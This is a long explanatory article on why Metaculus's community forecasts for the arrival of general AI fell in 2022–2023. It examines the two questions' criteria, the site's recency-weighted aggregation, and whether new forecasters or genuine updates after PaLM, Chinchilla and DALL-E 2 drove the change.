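# The fall in Metaculus's forecast dates for general AI, 2022–2023

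## What Metaculus asked, and how it combined the answers

Since 2020, the public forecasting website Metaculus has asked two questions about when somebody will announce the first general AI system, meaning a machine competent at many kinds of task. In late 2021 the combined forecast on the harder question was in the 2040s. It fell sharply in April and May 2022, moved partway back by September, and fell again to about 2032 after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Commentators disagree over whether the forecast moved because forecasters had learned something, because new people had joined, because users copied one another, or because they overreacted to the news.

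People outside the site cared about the dates because they had begun to treat them as a public gauge. One post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, took its title from the two then-current forecasts (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) and raised the possibility that they were a fire alarm, a signal to everyone at once that it is time to act. Whether the dates can be read this way depends on how the two questions were worded and how Metaculus combined several hundred opinions into one date.

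### A forecasting site that pays in points

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Anyone who opens an account may forecast on its public questions, and no one checks whether users who forecast on AI know anything about it. Users state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus is not a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Forecasters earn points and a place on a leaderboard for ordinary questions, including the two about AI. Only special tournaments offer cash prizes.

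Metaculus awards points using a logarithmic rule. For a question about a date, according to its *Scores FAQ*, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster's curve had at the date on which the event happened. The higher the curve at that date, the better the score. The rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve over dates so that a single bad miss doesn't produce an enormous penalty.

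At the time of the fall, users collected "Metaculus points", which the site has since replaced with two scores, one comparing a forecaster with chance and the other with fellow forecasters. When Metaculus introduced the first of these, it listed as an advantage that users who make more accurate predictions across the site end up with a higher total, which was also true of the old points. This rewards forecasting on many questions and gives users little reason to spend a week on a single forecast, especially for a question that closes on December 24, 2199 and will produce no final score until someone builds a general AI. Users may still have put careful thought into their forecasts.

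### The weaker question

The easier of the two, question 3479 (hereafter "the weaker question"), dates from January 2020 and asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the text. The question's author wanted a tighter estimate than surveys of experts had given. In one such survey, half of the AI researchers put a 50% chance on "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later.

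To settle the question, one system has to meet four resolution criteria. The question's text describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person.

The first is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person without seeing either and try to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* restates this requirement as convincing the judges that the human is the AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, rated this the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can change their approach when they find a weakness, whereas the questions on a written exam are fixed.

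The second test is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the dataset Winogrande, on which people also reach 90%. Each Winograd item requires interpreting a word that grammar alone leaves ambiguous. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", a reader knows from experience with trophies and suitcases that "it" means the trophy.

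The third is the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020. The system must match the 75th percentile of that year's candidates, a score of 600 in 2016. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams but any number of other mathematics problems.

The last requires the system to learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of real-time play. The system gets only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. Rewards in the game are so sparse that a program playing at random almost never finds one.

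The system must also be "unified", which rules out combining four specialist programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing a game. A public demonstration is enough to resolve the question, as is a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could do all this. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date of the first public description of the system and its abilities, so a laboratory could have a qualifying system for a year while the question stayed open.

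### The stronger question

Question 5121, the stronger question, opened on 23 August 2020 (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020). Most mentions of "Metaculus' AGI date" refer to this question. It drops the word "weakly", and its four tests are ones that "at least some humans" could complete, a far higher bar than what a typical graduate could do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where users bet play money, gives the full criteria.

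Here the Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial, meaning that the organisers instruct the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to unmask the machine. Participants may send text, images and audio files. A single pass is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.

The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without help when given suitable robotic arms and instructions written for people. It needs to succeed only once.

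The other two tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Both come from research groups that included the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine to elementary mathematics, and the system needs an average of 90% with no subject below 75%. APPS consists of programming problems, and the system must solve 90% of those at job-interview level with the first program it generates for each. A program must pass every check attached to the problem to count as a solution.

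The "unified" clause appears again, with the model car in place of the video game. The question can be resolved in nearly the same ways, except that the committee of the author and two experts can now settle it on its own judgement without waiting for a dispute. Metaculus edited the wording of its AI questions while they were open, though its stated policy is to avoid changing terms once people have begun to forecast.

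### What a system could pass and still not do

None of this amounts to a test of whether a machine can do people's jobs. A system could meet the weaker criteria without hands and without the ability to keep a project going from one week to the next. Suppose that a company took one large network and trained it further on school mathematics, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. The same weights would handle every task, and the network could talk about each of them, so it would arguably count as unified, and it might still be useless at keeping a firm's accounts. (A strict committee could object, since the clause also speaks of a single system applicable to many problems.)

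The stronger criteria come closer to general ability but leave out most of what people do in a working day. Assembling a kit from printed instructions is very different from finding a leak behind a wall. MMLU tests whether a candidate can recognise the right answer among four options, but lawyers and nurses have to do much more than that. APPS problems are short and self-contained, and each comes with a statement of what counts as a correct answer, which people who maintain old software seldom get. *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that lists such forecasts, warns that a system that met the criteria would not replace all human tasks.

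Conversely, an AI could do most of the world's office work without resolving the stronger question, if it could not build a model Ferrari or if ninety minutes of hard questions revealed that it was a machine.

Because a system must pass all four tests, the question resolves only when the last one is passed, and the probability of passing all four by a given year cannot exceed that of the least likely test. If a forecaster gives each of the three tests of language and knowledge a 90% chance by 2030 and the robotic assembly 40%, her forecast for the whole question cannot be above 40%. News about language models should change her date for the stronger question only to the extent that she had expected language to be the obstacle, or that the news also bears on robotics. It is hard to know whether users reason this way. Nobody has established how many read the detailed criteria, and those who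 answer the title alone are forecasting their own vaguer version of the event.

### From a curve to a date

Metaculus asks forecasters on these questions for a probability distribution rather than a single year. The distribution is a curve over all the dates on the scale, and the area under any part of it is the chance that the event happens in that period. The user drags one slider to set the peak and others to set the width and skew. Someone with a more complicated view, such as that AI will either arrive soon or take most of a century, can combine up to five bell-shaped components and weight them. On both questions, forecasters can also put some probability beyond the end of the scale, in case no such system appears before 2200.

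The area under the curve to the left of a date t is the probability F(t) that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date at which F(t) = 0.5. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which F(t) = 0.25 and F(t) = 0.75, so half of the probability lies between them.

In February 2025, for example, 1,499 people had forecast on the stronger question, and their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of the event by October 2026 (the lower quartile), 50% by April 2030 (the median) and 75% by April 2038 (the upper quartile). The curve was much more stretched on the later side, with eight years between the median and the upper quartile, compared with three and a half between the lower quartile and the median, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond the end of 2199. A month earlier, the forecast for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be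 devised*, had the same lopsided shape, with a median of December 2026 and quartiles of September 2025 and October 2029. About 0.4% of its probability fell on dates before 27 March 2020, nearly five years in the past, probably because the bell-shaped components of the curve have tails on both sides.

The long right-hand tail is one reason to quote medians. A mean date would depend heavily on how much probability people assign to the 22nd century, so the "expected" year of 2036 on Manifold's copy of the question is not comparable with a Metaculus median.

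When a forecast spreads its probability thinly over many years, a modest change of opinion moves the median a long way. If it puts about 2% on each year around the median, shifting ten percentage points from later dates to earlier ones makes the median five years earlier. At 5% per year, the same shift makes it two years earlier. A ten-year drop in the headline date can therefore come from a shift in belief that would look unremarkable if expressed as the chance of general AI by 2040.

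### The weight of the newest forecasts

Metaculus publishes one curve for everybody, the community prediction, and does not give each user an equal say in it. Metaculus describes the calculation in steps. It keeps only the latest forecast from each user. It numbers these from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, n = N. Each forecast then receives a weight

w(n) ∝ e^(√n),

that is, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the square root of the forecast's place in the queue. On a yes-or-no question the result is a weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a question about dates Metaculus combines the weighted curves into a single curve and reads the median and quartiles off that.

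On a question with 298 forecasters, about as many as the stronger question had in April 2022, the newest forecast gets 3% of the total weight, nine times an equal share. The newest 18 forecasts, 6% of all forecasts, get about 43% of the weight, and the newest 23 get just over half. The oldest 149, half of all forecasts, together get less than 0.5%. The first forecast gets about one twelve-millionth of the weight of the newest.

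The choice of 18 comes from a rule of thumb in the FAQ that roughly √N forecasters must enter or update a forecast before the community prediction changes substantially. The square root of 298 is a little over 17. The rule follows from the formula. When N is large, the exponent for a forecast √N places behind the newest is lower by about one half, so the newest √N forecasts always hold close to 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the weight. They hold somewhat more when N is small. With 1,499 forecasters, the newest 39 hold about 41%.

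An invented case gives a feel for the effect. Let each of the 280 older forecasters put 30% on general AI by 2040, and let the 18 newest put 70% on it. A plain average over heads is 32%. Averaged with Metaculus' weights, the figure is 47%, and the community's median date now lies only a little after 2040, although none of the 280 has changed a single number. (With equal weights, it would have taken about 125 people at 70%, out of the 298, to produce the same figure.)

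This rule, called recency weighting, gives newer forecasts more weight in the community prediction. People forecast once and don't return, so a forecast about AI from 2020 may no longer reflect its owner's opinion. Metaculus says that it designed the aggregate to respond to big changes of opinion while remaining fairly insensitive to outliers. It has loosely called the community prediction a "time-weighted" median, but as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forecast's weight depends on how many others came after it, not on when it was made. An old forecast therefore keeps its influence in a quiet month. But when a striking piece of news brings a few dozen people to the page, every forecast entered before that week loses weight, including ten-day-old forecasts from people who saw the news and thought it unimportant.

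Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* describes a button that lets users re-enter an unchanged forecast so that it counts as their most recent. Pressing it has no effect on the user's own score, so the only reward is a better aggregate. People who have just changed their minds have a stronger motive to return to the page than those who haven't, and the aggregate gives more weight to people who return.

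The rule was in force throughout the period in dispute. Forecasters were quoting the square-root version of it in April 2022, while the median was falling, and the FAQ still gives it. The FAQ now also says that the aggregate leaves out automated forecasters by default, and that a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner renews it. The time limit makes little difference here, because the stronger question runs for 179 years, so a forecast on it lasts almost 18 years. Until November 2024, Metaculus also computed a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good track records. The dates that people argued about in 2022 and 2023 were community predictions.

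### Four explanations for a falling date

The simplest explanation for the fall is that forecasters learned facts about AI that justified an earlier date. If so, people who were already on the site should have moved their own forecasts earlier, and should have had no reason to move them back until they learned something new.

A composition effect is a change in an aggregate caused by a change in who is forecasting, rather than by individuals changing their minds. The post on "super short" timelines mentioned above raised this as a possibility and cautioned readers to allow for an inflow of forecasters after recent developments. Recency weighting makes such effects larger, because newcomers' forecasts are the most recent when they join and so get the most weight. It can also produce a composition effect without newcomers, if the users who return to update their forecasts have different views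 from those who don't.

Forecasters herd when they see other people's forecasts and move towards them without new evidence of their own. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that, the page shows the crowd's median and quartiles next to the user's own, unless the user has chosen to hide them. Deferring to a crowd is often sensible and may well improve a newcomer's forecast, but it harms the aggregate, which counts the same opinion again as if somebody had reached it independently.

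Recency bias is a forecaster's tendency to give the latest news more weight than it deserves. Recency weighting is a step in Metaculus' arithmetic, and it would work the same way if no forecaster had that bias. The two can compound. If a user overreacts to a new model and forecasts right away, their exaggerated forecast gets the most weight because it is the newest, and it keeps that weight until enough other people have forecast after it.

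## 2020 to April 2022: from 2032 to the late 2040s, then a sudden fall

Bloggers and forum users recorded most of the dated readings of Metaculus's forecasts from the first two years. Many did not say which of the two questions they were citing. On 20 April 2022, the forecast was 2032 for the weaker question and 2045 for the stronger one, so assigning a reading to the wrong question can cause an error of more than a decade.

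### Which question stood at 2036

On 12 April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that Metaculus's forecast for when the first AGI would become publicly known had fallen by six years, to 2036. Greg Colbourn replied that the date had been at its lowest, 2032, in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021. Another commenter said the forecast was also 2032 in November 2020. Earlier in April 2022, the median had fallen from 2043 to 2039 within a week.

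Although Leong wrote "AGI", this history is much more likely to be that of the weaker question than the stronger one. On 18 April, Scott Alexander (2022) described the weaker question by name in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, a round-up of forecasting news on his blog. He wrote that the forecast had been at 2033 in 2020, had drifted around the 2040s for the past year or so, and had then plummeted to 2033 in the previous week. Those dates match the ones in Leong's thread to within about a year.

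Two days later, a commenter replying to Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, listed both questions. The weaker one had a median of 2032, with quartiles of 2026 and 2044, and the stronger one had a median of 2045, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067. If Leong's 2036 had been for the stronger question, that question's date would have to have risen by nine years in eight days, in the same fortnight that people were remarking on how fast the weaker question's date was falling.

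Other details support this. Ryan Carey warned under Leong's post that the question covered only "four tasks that are already almost solved", which fits the weaker question's Winograd sentences and school mathematics better than the stronger question's robot building a model Ferrari. The stronger question was open for only the last nine days of August 2020, so it had little time to reach a low point that month. The question with 298 forecasters, on which the median went from 2043 to 2039, was probably the weaker one too, because another commenter on Leong's post counted 284 forecasters a month before the post and 354 on the day.

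A plot from the following year allows a rough check. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a user plotted the stronger question's date over time and fitted straight lines to it. The line through all the data falls by 5.5 years per calendar year, so that the forecast date equals the current date in October 2025. Working back from there gives 2045 for 20 April 2022. A steeper line, through the readings from 2022 onwards, falls by 16 years per year and gives 2048. Straight lines are a crude summary of a curve that rose and then fell, but both dates are well after 2036.

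| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| August and November 2020 | 2032* | |
| October 2021 | 2047* | |
| Early April 2022 | 2043, then 2039* | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036* | |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |

An asterisk marks the readings whose question is an inference from the evidence above.

This leaves no firmly dated figure for the stronger question before 20 April 2022. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who commented on the plot, described it as an inverted V, with the forecast date moving later throughout 2021 and then falling steeply in 2022 and 2023. Others in the thread disputed exactly when the turn came. It is therefore uncertain how far the date had already fallen by 20 April.

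Two further readings do not fit into the table. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), an earlier column on Alexander's blog, reports that forecasters in February 2021 expected AGI between 2035 and 2040. The column does not make clear which question this was, but the range is consistent with the weaker question's move from 2032 to 2047. The Decoder's July 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives mid-2057 as the stronger question's date in July 2022, which conflicts with the other readings. The date would then have had to move twelve years later between April and July 2022, whereas a commenter on the plot saw a steep drop early in the year and little change after it. A reading from around the end of 2021 would fit the plot better, so the journalist may have taken the figure from the wrong point on the chart.

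The median date on the weaker question fell quickly over a few days in April 2022. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose writer checked the question after reading Alexander's column, records a median of November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April, 14 June 2032 less than three hours later, and 6 February 2032 by 5:30 the next morning. Over the following day it moved by only another week. The five-month drop in one afternoon was too fast to be explained by anything forecasters could have learned about AI in that time. Under recency weighting, about twenty new forecasts were enough to shift the median, and Alexander had just sent his readers to the page.

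Metaculus had also asked its users to predict how this forecast would change. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) opened in July 2020, a month before the stronger question, and 81 people answered it. When it closed on 26 April 2022, their median answer was May 2035, with half of the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The weaker question was then at about 2032. Either many of the 81 had answered long before and not updated their predictions, or they expected the date to move later again. The question resolved as June 2030, earlier than their lower quartile.

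### Why the dates rose while the models improved

The rise in 2021 needs explaining as much as the fall does. The obvious reference point in 2020 was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described that May. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In January 2021 OpenAI showed DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and that summer it released Codex, which wrote computer programs. In December DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published results for a larger language model called Gopher. It answered 60% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-3 and the 90% required by the stronger Metaculus question.

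Gwern could not reconcile this with the chart. As far as he could see, research in 2021 had gone much as believers in scaling had expected. Scaling is the idea that neural networks keep getting more capable as their size, data and computing power increase. On that view, the dates should have stayed where they were or moved earlier.

The passage of time alone explains one year of the fifteen-year rise. Each month without general AI rules out arrival in that month, which pushes a forecast later. For example, a forecaster might think that the chance of arrival is the same every year, given that it has not happened yet. If her median is twelve years away, that yearly chance is about 5.6%. Fourteen months later, with no general AI, her median is still twelve years away, so it has moved from 2032 to 2033. To reach 2047 by October 2021, she would have had to halve the yearly chance to about 2.7%.

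#### No successor to GPT-3

Colbourn wondered whether the forecast date had moved later because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. This makes sense, because someone who expected a much larger model every year or so, and did not get one, would learn that progress was slower or more expensive than they had thought.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, however. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 fifteen months later, so a forecaster who extended that schedule would have expected GPT-4 in about September 2021 and had no reason to be disappointed before then. If the February 2021 reading belongs to the weaker question, the forecast date had already slipped by three to eight years within nine months of GPT-3's release. Disappointment that GPT-4 had not appeared could have helped push the date to its peak in October, but it is very unlikely to have started the climb.

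#### Fading interest

Colbourn called the August 2020 forecast of 2032 a low point, which implies that the date had previously been later. At that time, outsiders were first getting access to GPT-3 and posting what it could do. A few dozen impressed people may have visited the page that summer, entered early dates and not returned. If users with more typical opinions added forecasts over the following year, recency weighting would have made these count for more than the earlier ones, and the median would have risen without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI.

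The question had only 284 forecasters as late as March 2022, after more than two years, so a handful of sceptics forecasting in a quiet spring could have moved the median by years. The medians alone can't show whether this happened, because they would look the same if forecasters had really changed their minds. But of the possible explanations, this one best fits a gradual rise that started soon after the excitement over GPT-3, and it doesn't depend on bad news about AI, of which there was little in 2021.

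#### Harder criteria

Metaculus changed the stronger question after people had begun to forecast on it. The question opened in August 2020, but two of its four tests use benchmarks that Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published later, MMLU in September 2020 and APPS, a set of programming problems, in May 2021. A third test, of robotics, specifies a "circa-2021" model car, so its wording probably also changed after the question opened. It is unclear what the question required before these changes.

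If the programming test was added to the existing ones, it can only have made the event less likely by any given date. If it replaced another test, the effect depends on which one. APPS was demanding, as none of the models its makers tried in 2021 completely solved even 1% of the interview-level problems, and the question requires 90%. An edit does not change forecasts already entered, so any effect would have come through later forecasts, which carried the most weight. The edits quite possibly account for part of the stronger question's rise in 2021.

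Changes to the criteria cannot explain why the weaker question's forecast date moved about fifteen years later. An early version of the question's text survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the copy that Our World in Data republished in March 2023 contains the same four tests with the same thresholds.

The question's name did change. The early version was about the first "Artificial General Intelligence", and its author admitted that the definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about matching human intelligence. By 18 April 2022 the title had "weakly general AI" instead. People who read only titles should expect a weakly general system sooner than a general one, so the new name would tend to make forecasts earlier. It therefore doesn't explain the move to later dates in 2021. It could have contributed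 a little to the fall if Metaculus changed the name in the spring of 2022, but the date of the change is unknown.

### Three papers in nine days

Alexander connected the fall with three announcements: DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on 29 March 2022, Google's PaLM on 4 April, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 6 April. These were quite different kinds of evidence, relevant to different tests.

#### PaLM

Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and took about eight times as much computation to train. The weaker question's test of ambiguous sentences uses the Winogrande dataset and requires a score of 90%. PaLM scored 85.1% after seeing a few examples, while GPT-3 had scored 77.7% under similar conditions. PaLM had therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between GPT-3's score and the required one.

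PaLM also solved 58% of a set of word problems from primary-school mathematics. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on thousands of such problems, with a second model to check its answers. PaLM needed only eight worked examples and a calculator. When the examples showed the reasoning line by line, PaLM wrote out its own reasoning before answering. This is only indirect evidence about the SAT test, because SAT problems are harder and the Metaculus question requires the system to read them from images of the pages, while PaLM could take in only text.

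For the stronger question the relevant number is PaLM's 69% on MMLU. That was far above GPT-3's 44% and still well short of 90%.

#### Chinchilla

The Chinchilla paper was mainly about how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best combination. They concluded that laboratories had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as computation increases.

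To test this, they built Chinchilla using the same amount of computation as Gopher. They gave it 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), more than four times as many as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60%.

Neither question tests training efficiency directly, but the result mattered because it applied to every later model. Google had designed PaLM before the paper came out and trained it on 780 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, a model of its size should have been trained on about 11 trillion, fourteen times as many, so PaLM could have performed a good deal better. To follow the rule at larger scales, a laboratory would have to find enough good text, and in 2022 it was an open question whether that much existed.

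#### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 produced the images that people shared, but it was the least relevant to the questions' criteria. None of the eight tests in the two questions requires a system to generate images. The weaker question requires a system to interpret them, and participants in the stronger question's Turing test may send images but don't have to.

DALL-E 2 was also a smaller step than it looked to the public, who were comparing it with the DALL-E of January 2021. OpenAI had published an intermediate system, GLIDE, in December 2021. When OpenAI's researchers showed people pictures from both systems, the judges chose DALL-E 2's as more realistic 49% of the time, a tie, and as more varied 71% of the time. Forecasters who had read the GLIDE paper therefore learned little about image generation from DALL-E 2's release in April.

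None of the three papers helped with Montezuma's Revenge or the model car. Alexander mentioned in passing a fourth paper, on "Socratic Models", in which Google researchers had separate vision and language models work together by exchanging text. Such a system could handle a wider range of tasks than any of its models alone, but it is close to what the "unified" clause excludes.

### Were the milestones big enough?

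Alexander doubted that the announcements justified the fall. They did not seem to him to be bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous ten years. Yet forecasters had cut the remaining time from about twenty years to about ten in response. He added that he was no expert and that the results might justify the change. He also considered whether alarm spreading through a close-knit community had moved the forecast.

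He objects that if results of this size turn up every two or three years, a sensible forecast already allows for them, so the next one should change it little. Halving the remaining time after each result would soon produce absurd forecasts. Someone who began the decade expecting general AI in forty years, and halved the wait after each of four such results, would end the decade expecting it in two and a half years.

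Still, there is a good case for the forecasters. The forecast on the weaker question was 2032 in November 2020 and 2032 again on 20 April 2022, so the fall only reversed an earlier rise. Alexander himself noted that the date had been 2033 in 2020 and warned against exaggerating the importance of the fall. Somebody who thinks 2032 was reasonable after GPT-3 should regard the October 2021 forecast of 2047 as a mistake that had been corrected by April. This defends the April date but makes the forecast look less reliable, since it means the community was about fifteen years off at its peak for no obvious reason.

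One result can also be more informative than another of the same size. After GPT-3 it was reasonable to doubt that larger models would keep improving, and PaLM provided direct evidence against that doubt. On about a quarter of the 150 tasks in one large collection, it scored more than ten percentage points above the trend from its smaller versions. Google's researchers saw no sign that the benefits of scale were running out. Gwern's remark about 2021 weakens this argument, because Gopher had already shown gains from scale that December, and people who followed the research closely should have needed less convincing by April.

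The firmest evidence of a surprise is in the Chinchilla paper, which compares the model's MMLU score with predictions that professional forecasters made in 2021. They had expected the best model to reach 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022, more than a year ahead of schedule, which justified earlier dates. But MMLU is one of the stronger question's tests, and the fall that people recorded day by day was on the weaker question, which does not use it. A forecaster could reasonably move the weaker question's date earlier too, expecting a model that improves on law and medicine to improve on the SAT as well, but those gains would not help with the Atari game.

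"Halving the remaining time" also makes the change sound larger than it was. In early April the weaker question had its median at 2043, so the community gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by then. The forecast of 20 April put 50% on the period before 2032 and 75% on the period before 2044. If the probability between those two dates is spread evenly, the chance by 2043 had risen to about 73%. In terms of odds, that is a move from 1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the evidence that would justify it:

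new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI comes by 2043 ÷ probability of the evidence if it comes later).

The ratio in brackets has to be about 2.7, which means the spring's results must have been nearly three times as likely if weakly general AI arrives by 2043 as if it takes longer. That would be hard to defend for DALL-E 2 alone. It is high but not outlandish for a more efficient way to train every future language model, together with scores a year ahead of expectations. A forecaster who had been ignoring the field since 2020 could reach that ratio by catching up on Gopher at the same time.

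This calculation assumes that the same people were forecasting throughout and changed their minds after reading three papers. But the number of people forecasting on the question had grown by a quarter in the month before Leong's post.

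## April 2022: did forecasters change their minds, or did new ones arrive?

The economist Basil Halperin asked on 12 April 2022, in a comment under Leong's post about the fall to 2036, whether existing forecasters had moved their dates earlier or whether the fall was a composition effect, caused by the arrival of people who expected AI sooner. The published median would look the same either way. As a crude measure, Halperin noted that the number of forecasters on the question had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354.

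He wrote that both kinds of change would be equally informative in a market where people bet real money. A new trader who buys shares in an early date pushes up the price, and anyone who thinks the new price is too high can profit by selling until it comes down. If the price stays up, the earlier traders have accepted it. A Metaculus forecaster who thinks the newcomers are wrong can't bet against them and can at most re-enter an old forecast.

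### Seventy newcomers among 354

Another commenter in the thread, AllAmericanBreakfast, noted that about 60 people had joined in the previous few days. This fits the other counts. The question had 298 forecasters when the median stood at 2039, a few days before Leong's post. So about 56 of Halperin's 70 arrived while the median was falling from 2039 to 2036, and only about 14 arrived in the three or four weeks before that.

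Newcomers probably matter less for the first part of the fall, from 2043 to 2039. Nearly 18 new forecasts came in that week, so even if all 14 of the earlier newcomers arrived then, a few forecasts must have come from people already on the question. Forum users noted these counts in passing, and an error of three or four would invalidate the inference, but the counts are the only numerical evidence that some existing forecasters returned.

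Metaculus gave more weight to recent forecasts, so the larger group, once it arrived, had far more influence than its size would suggest. Its 70 people were a fifth of the 354 forecasters. Numbering the forecasts from oldest to newest, the nth has a weight of e^(√n). If the group's forecasts were the 70 newest, their share of the weight was the sum of e^(√n) for n from 285 to 354, divided by the same sum for n from 1 to 354. That is about 87%, which leaves 13% for the 284 people who had forecast earlier.

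Some invented figures show how this could affect the median. If each of the 284 earlier forecasters put 40% on weakly general AI by 2036 and each of the 70 new ones put 60% on it, the combined figure with equal weights would be 44%, and the community's median date would be later than 2036. With Metaculus's weights, the combined figure would be about 57%, and the median would be earlier than 2036. The median would therefore have moved from after 2036 to before it without any forecaster changing their mind.

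New forecasters could bring the median to 2036 without having extreme views. When they hold 87% of the weight, the overall median is close to their own, and it would reach that year if they gave general AI only a 52% chance of arriving by then.

The 87% is an upper limit, however, because an existing user who revises a forecast, or re-enters it unchanged, also goes to the front of the queue and pushes the arrivals back. Suppose 70 existing users had re-entered their forecasts of 40% during the same period, alternating with the arrivals. The arrivals would then have held about half the weight, and the combined figure would have been about 50%.

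By the same arithmetic, real changes of mind can look like an influx of new forecasters. If nobody had joined, and 70 of the original 284 had moved from 40% to 60%, the combined figure would have been 58%.

| Invented case | Equal weights | Metaculus's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people join at 60%; 284 stay at 40% | 44% | 57% |
| The same, but 70 of the 284 re-enter their 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Nobody joins; 70 of the 284 move from 40% to 60% | 45% | 58% |

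*Chance of weakly general AI by 2036. Above 50%, the median date is earlier than 2036.*

The cases in the first and last rows differ by one percentage point, so no one could tell them apart by looking at the median. The forecaster count shows that about 70 people joined in April 2022, so the last row can't fully describe that month. The count doesn't show how many earlier forecasters came back, or what the newcomers thought.

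Answering this question would require each user's dated forecasts. An analyst could separate the users who forecast before the spring's papers and left their forecasts unchanged, those who forecast before and then revised, and those who first forecast afterwards. The next step would be to recompute the median for 12 April without the new forecasters. If it still fell from 2043 to about 2036, the revisions would be enough to explain the fall. If it stayed near 2043, the new forecasters would be responsible. Repeating the calculation with equal weights would show how much of the movement came from the weighting formula.

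She would also have to check whether the newcomers to this question were new to the subject. Someone who had forecast on Metaculus's other AI questions for years might have changed his mind because of PaLM and entered a date on this question for the first time that week. He would count as a newcomer, even though his forecast reflected a real change of opinion. Nobody in Leong's thread made this split, and neither did Alexander in his column a week later, so they based their explanations on the totals.

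AllAmericanBreakfast guessed that a flood of attention had caused the drop. In this account, the papers had created hype, users of the forum LessWrong had panicked, and Alexander's blog had amplified it. The comment was posted six days before Alexander's column on the forecast, so it must refer to something he had published earlier. The commenter could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the papers or were following the crowd. The question was emotionally charged, concerned the distant future and offered no money, and giving an early date could signal membership in the group.

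### Alarm on LessWrong

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, Alexander pointed out that many of the people who forecast on AI at Metaculus also read LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. He knew of a case in which a debate there had moved a forecast. Two prominent AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had argued about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, and the relevant Metaculus question had shifted by a few percentage points.

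At the beginning of April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". His despair was genuine, though the title was an April Fool's joke. According to one reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity is very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He also claimed that people should still do what they can to improve the odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to think of it as dying with dignity.

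None of these claims is about when AI will arrive. Alexander thought that the post said nothing new about timing, but that its emotional framing had affected people more than earlier versions had, and that many who had been moderately panicked a few months before were now very panicked. He counted himself among the panicked. He worried about an information cascade, because the group was insular and Yudkowsky was persuasive, while other researchers working on the same problem were more optimistic. He did not know whether such a mood could shift a forecasting site's predictions.

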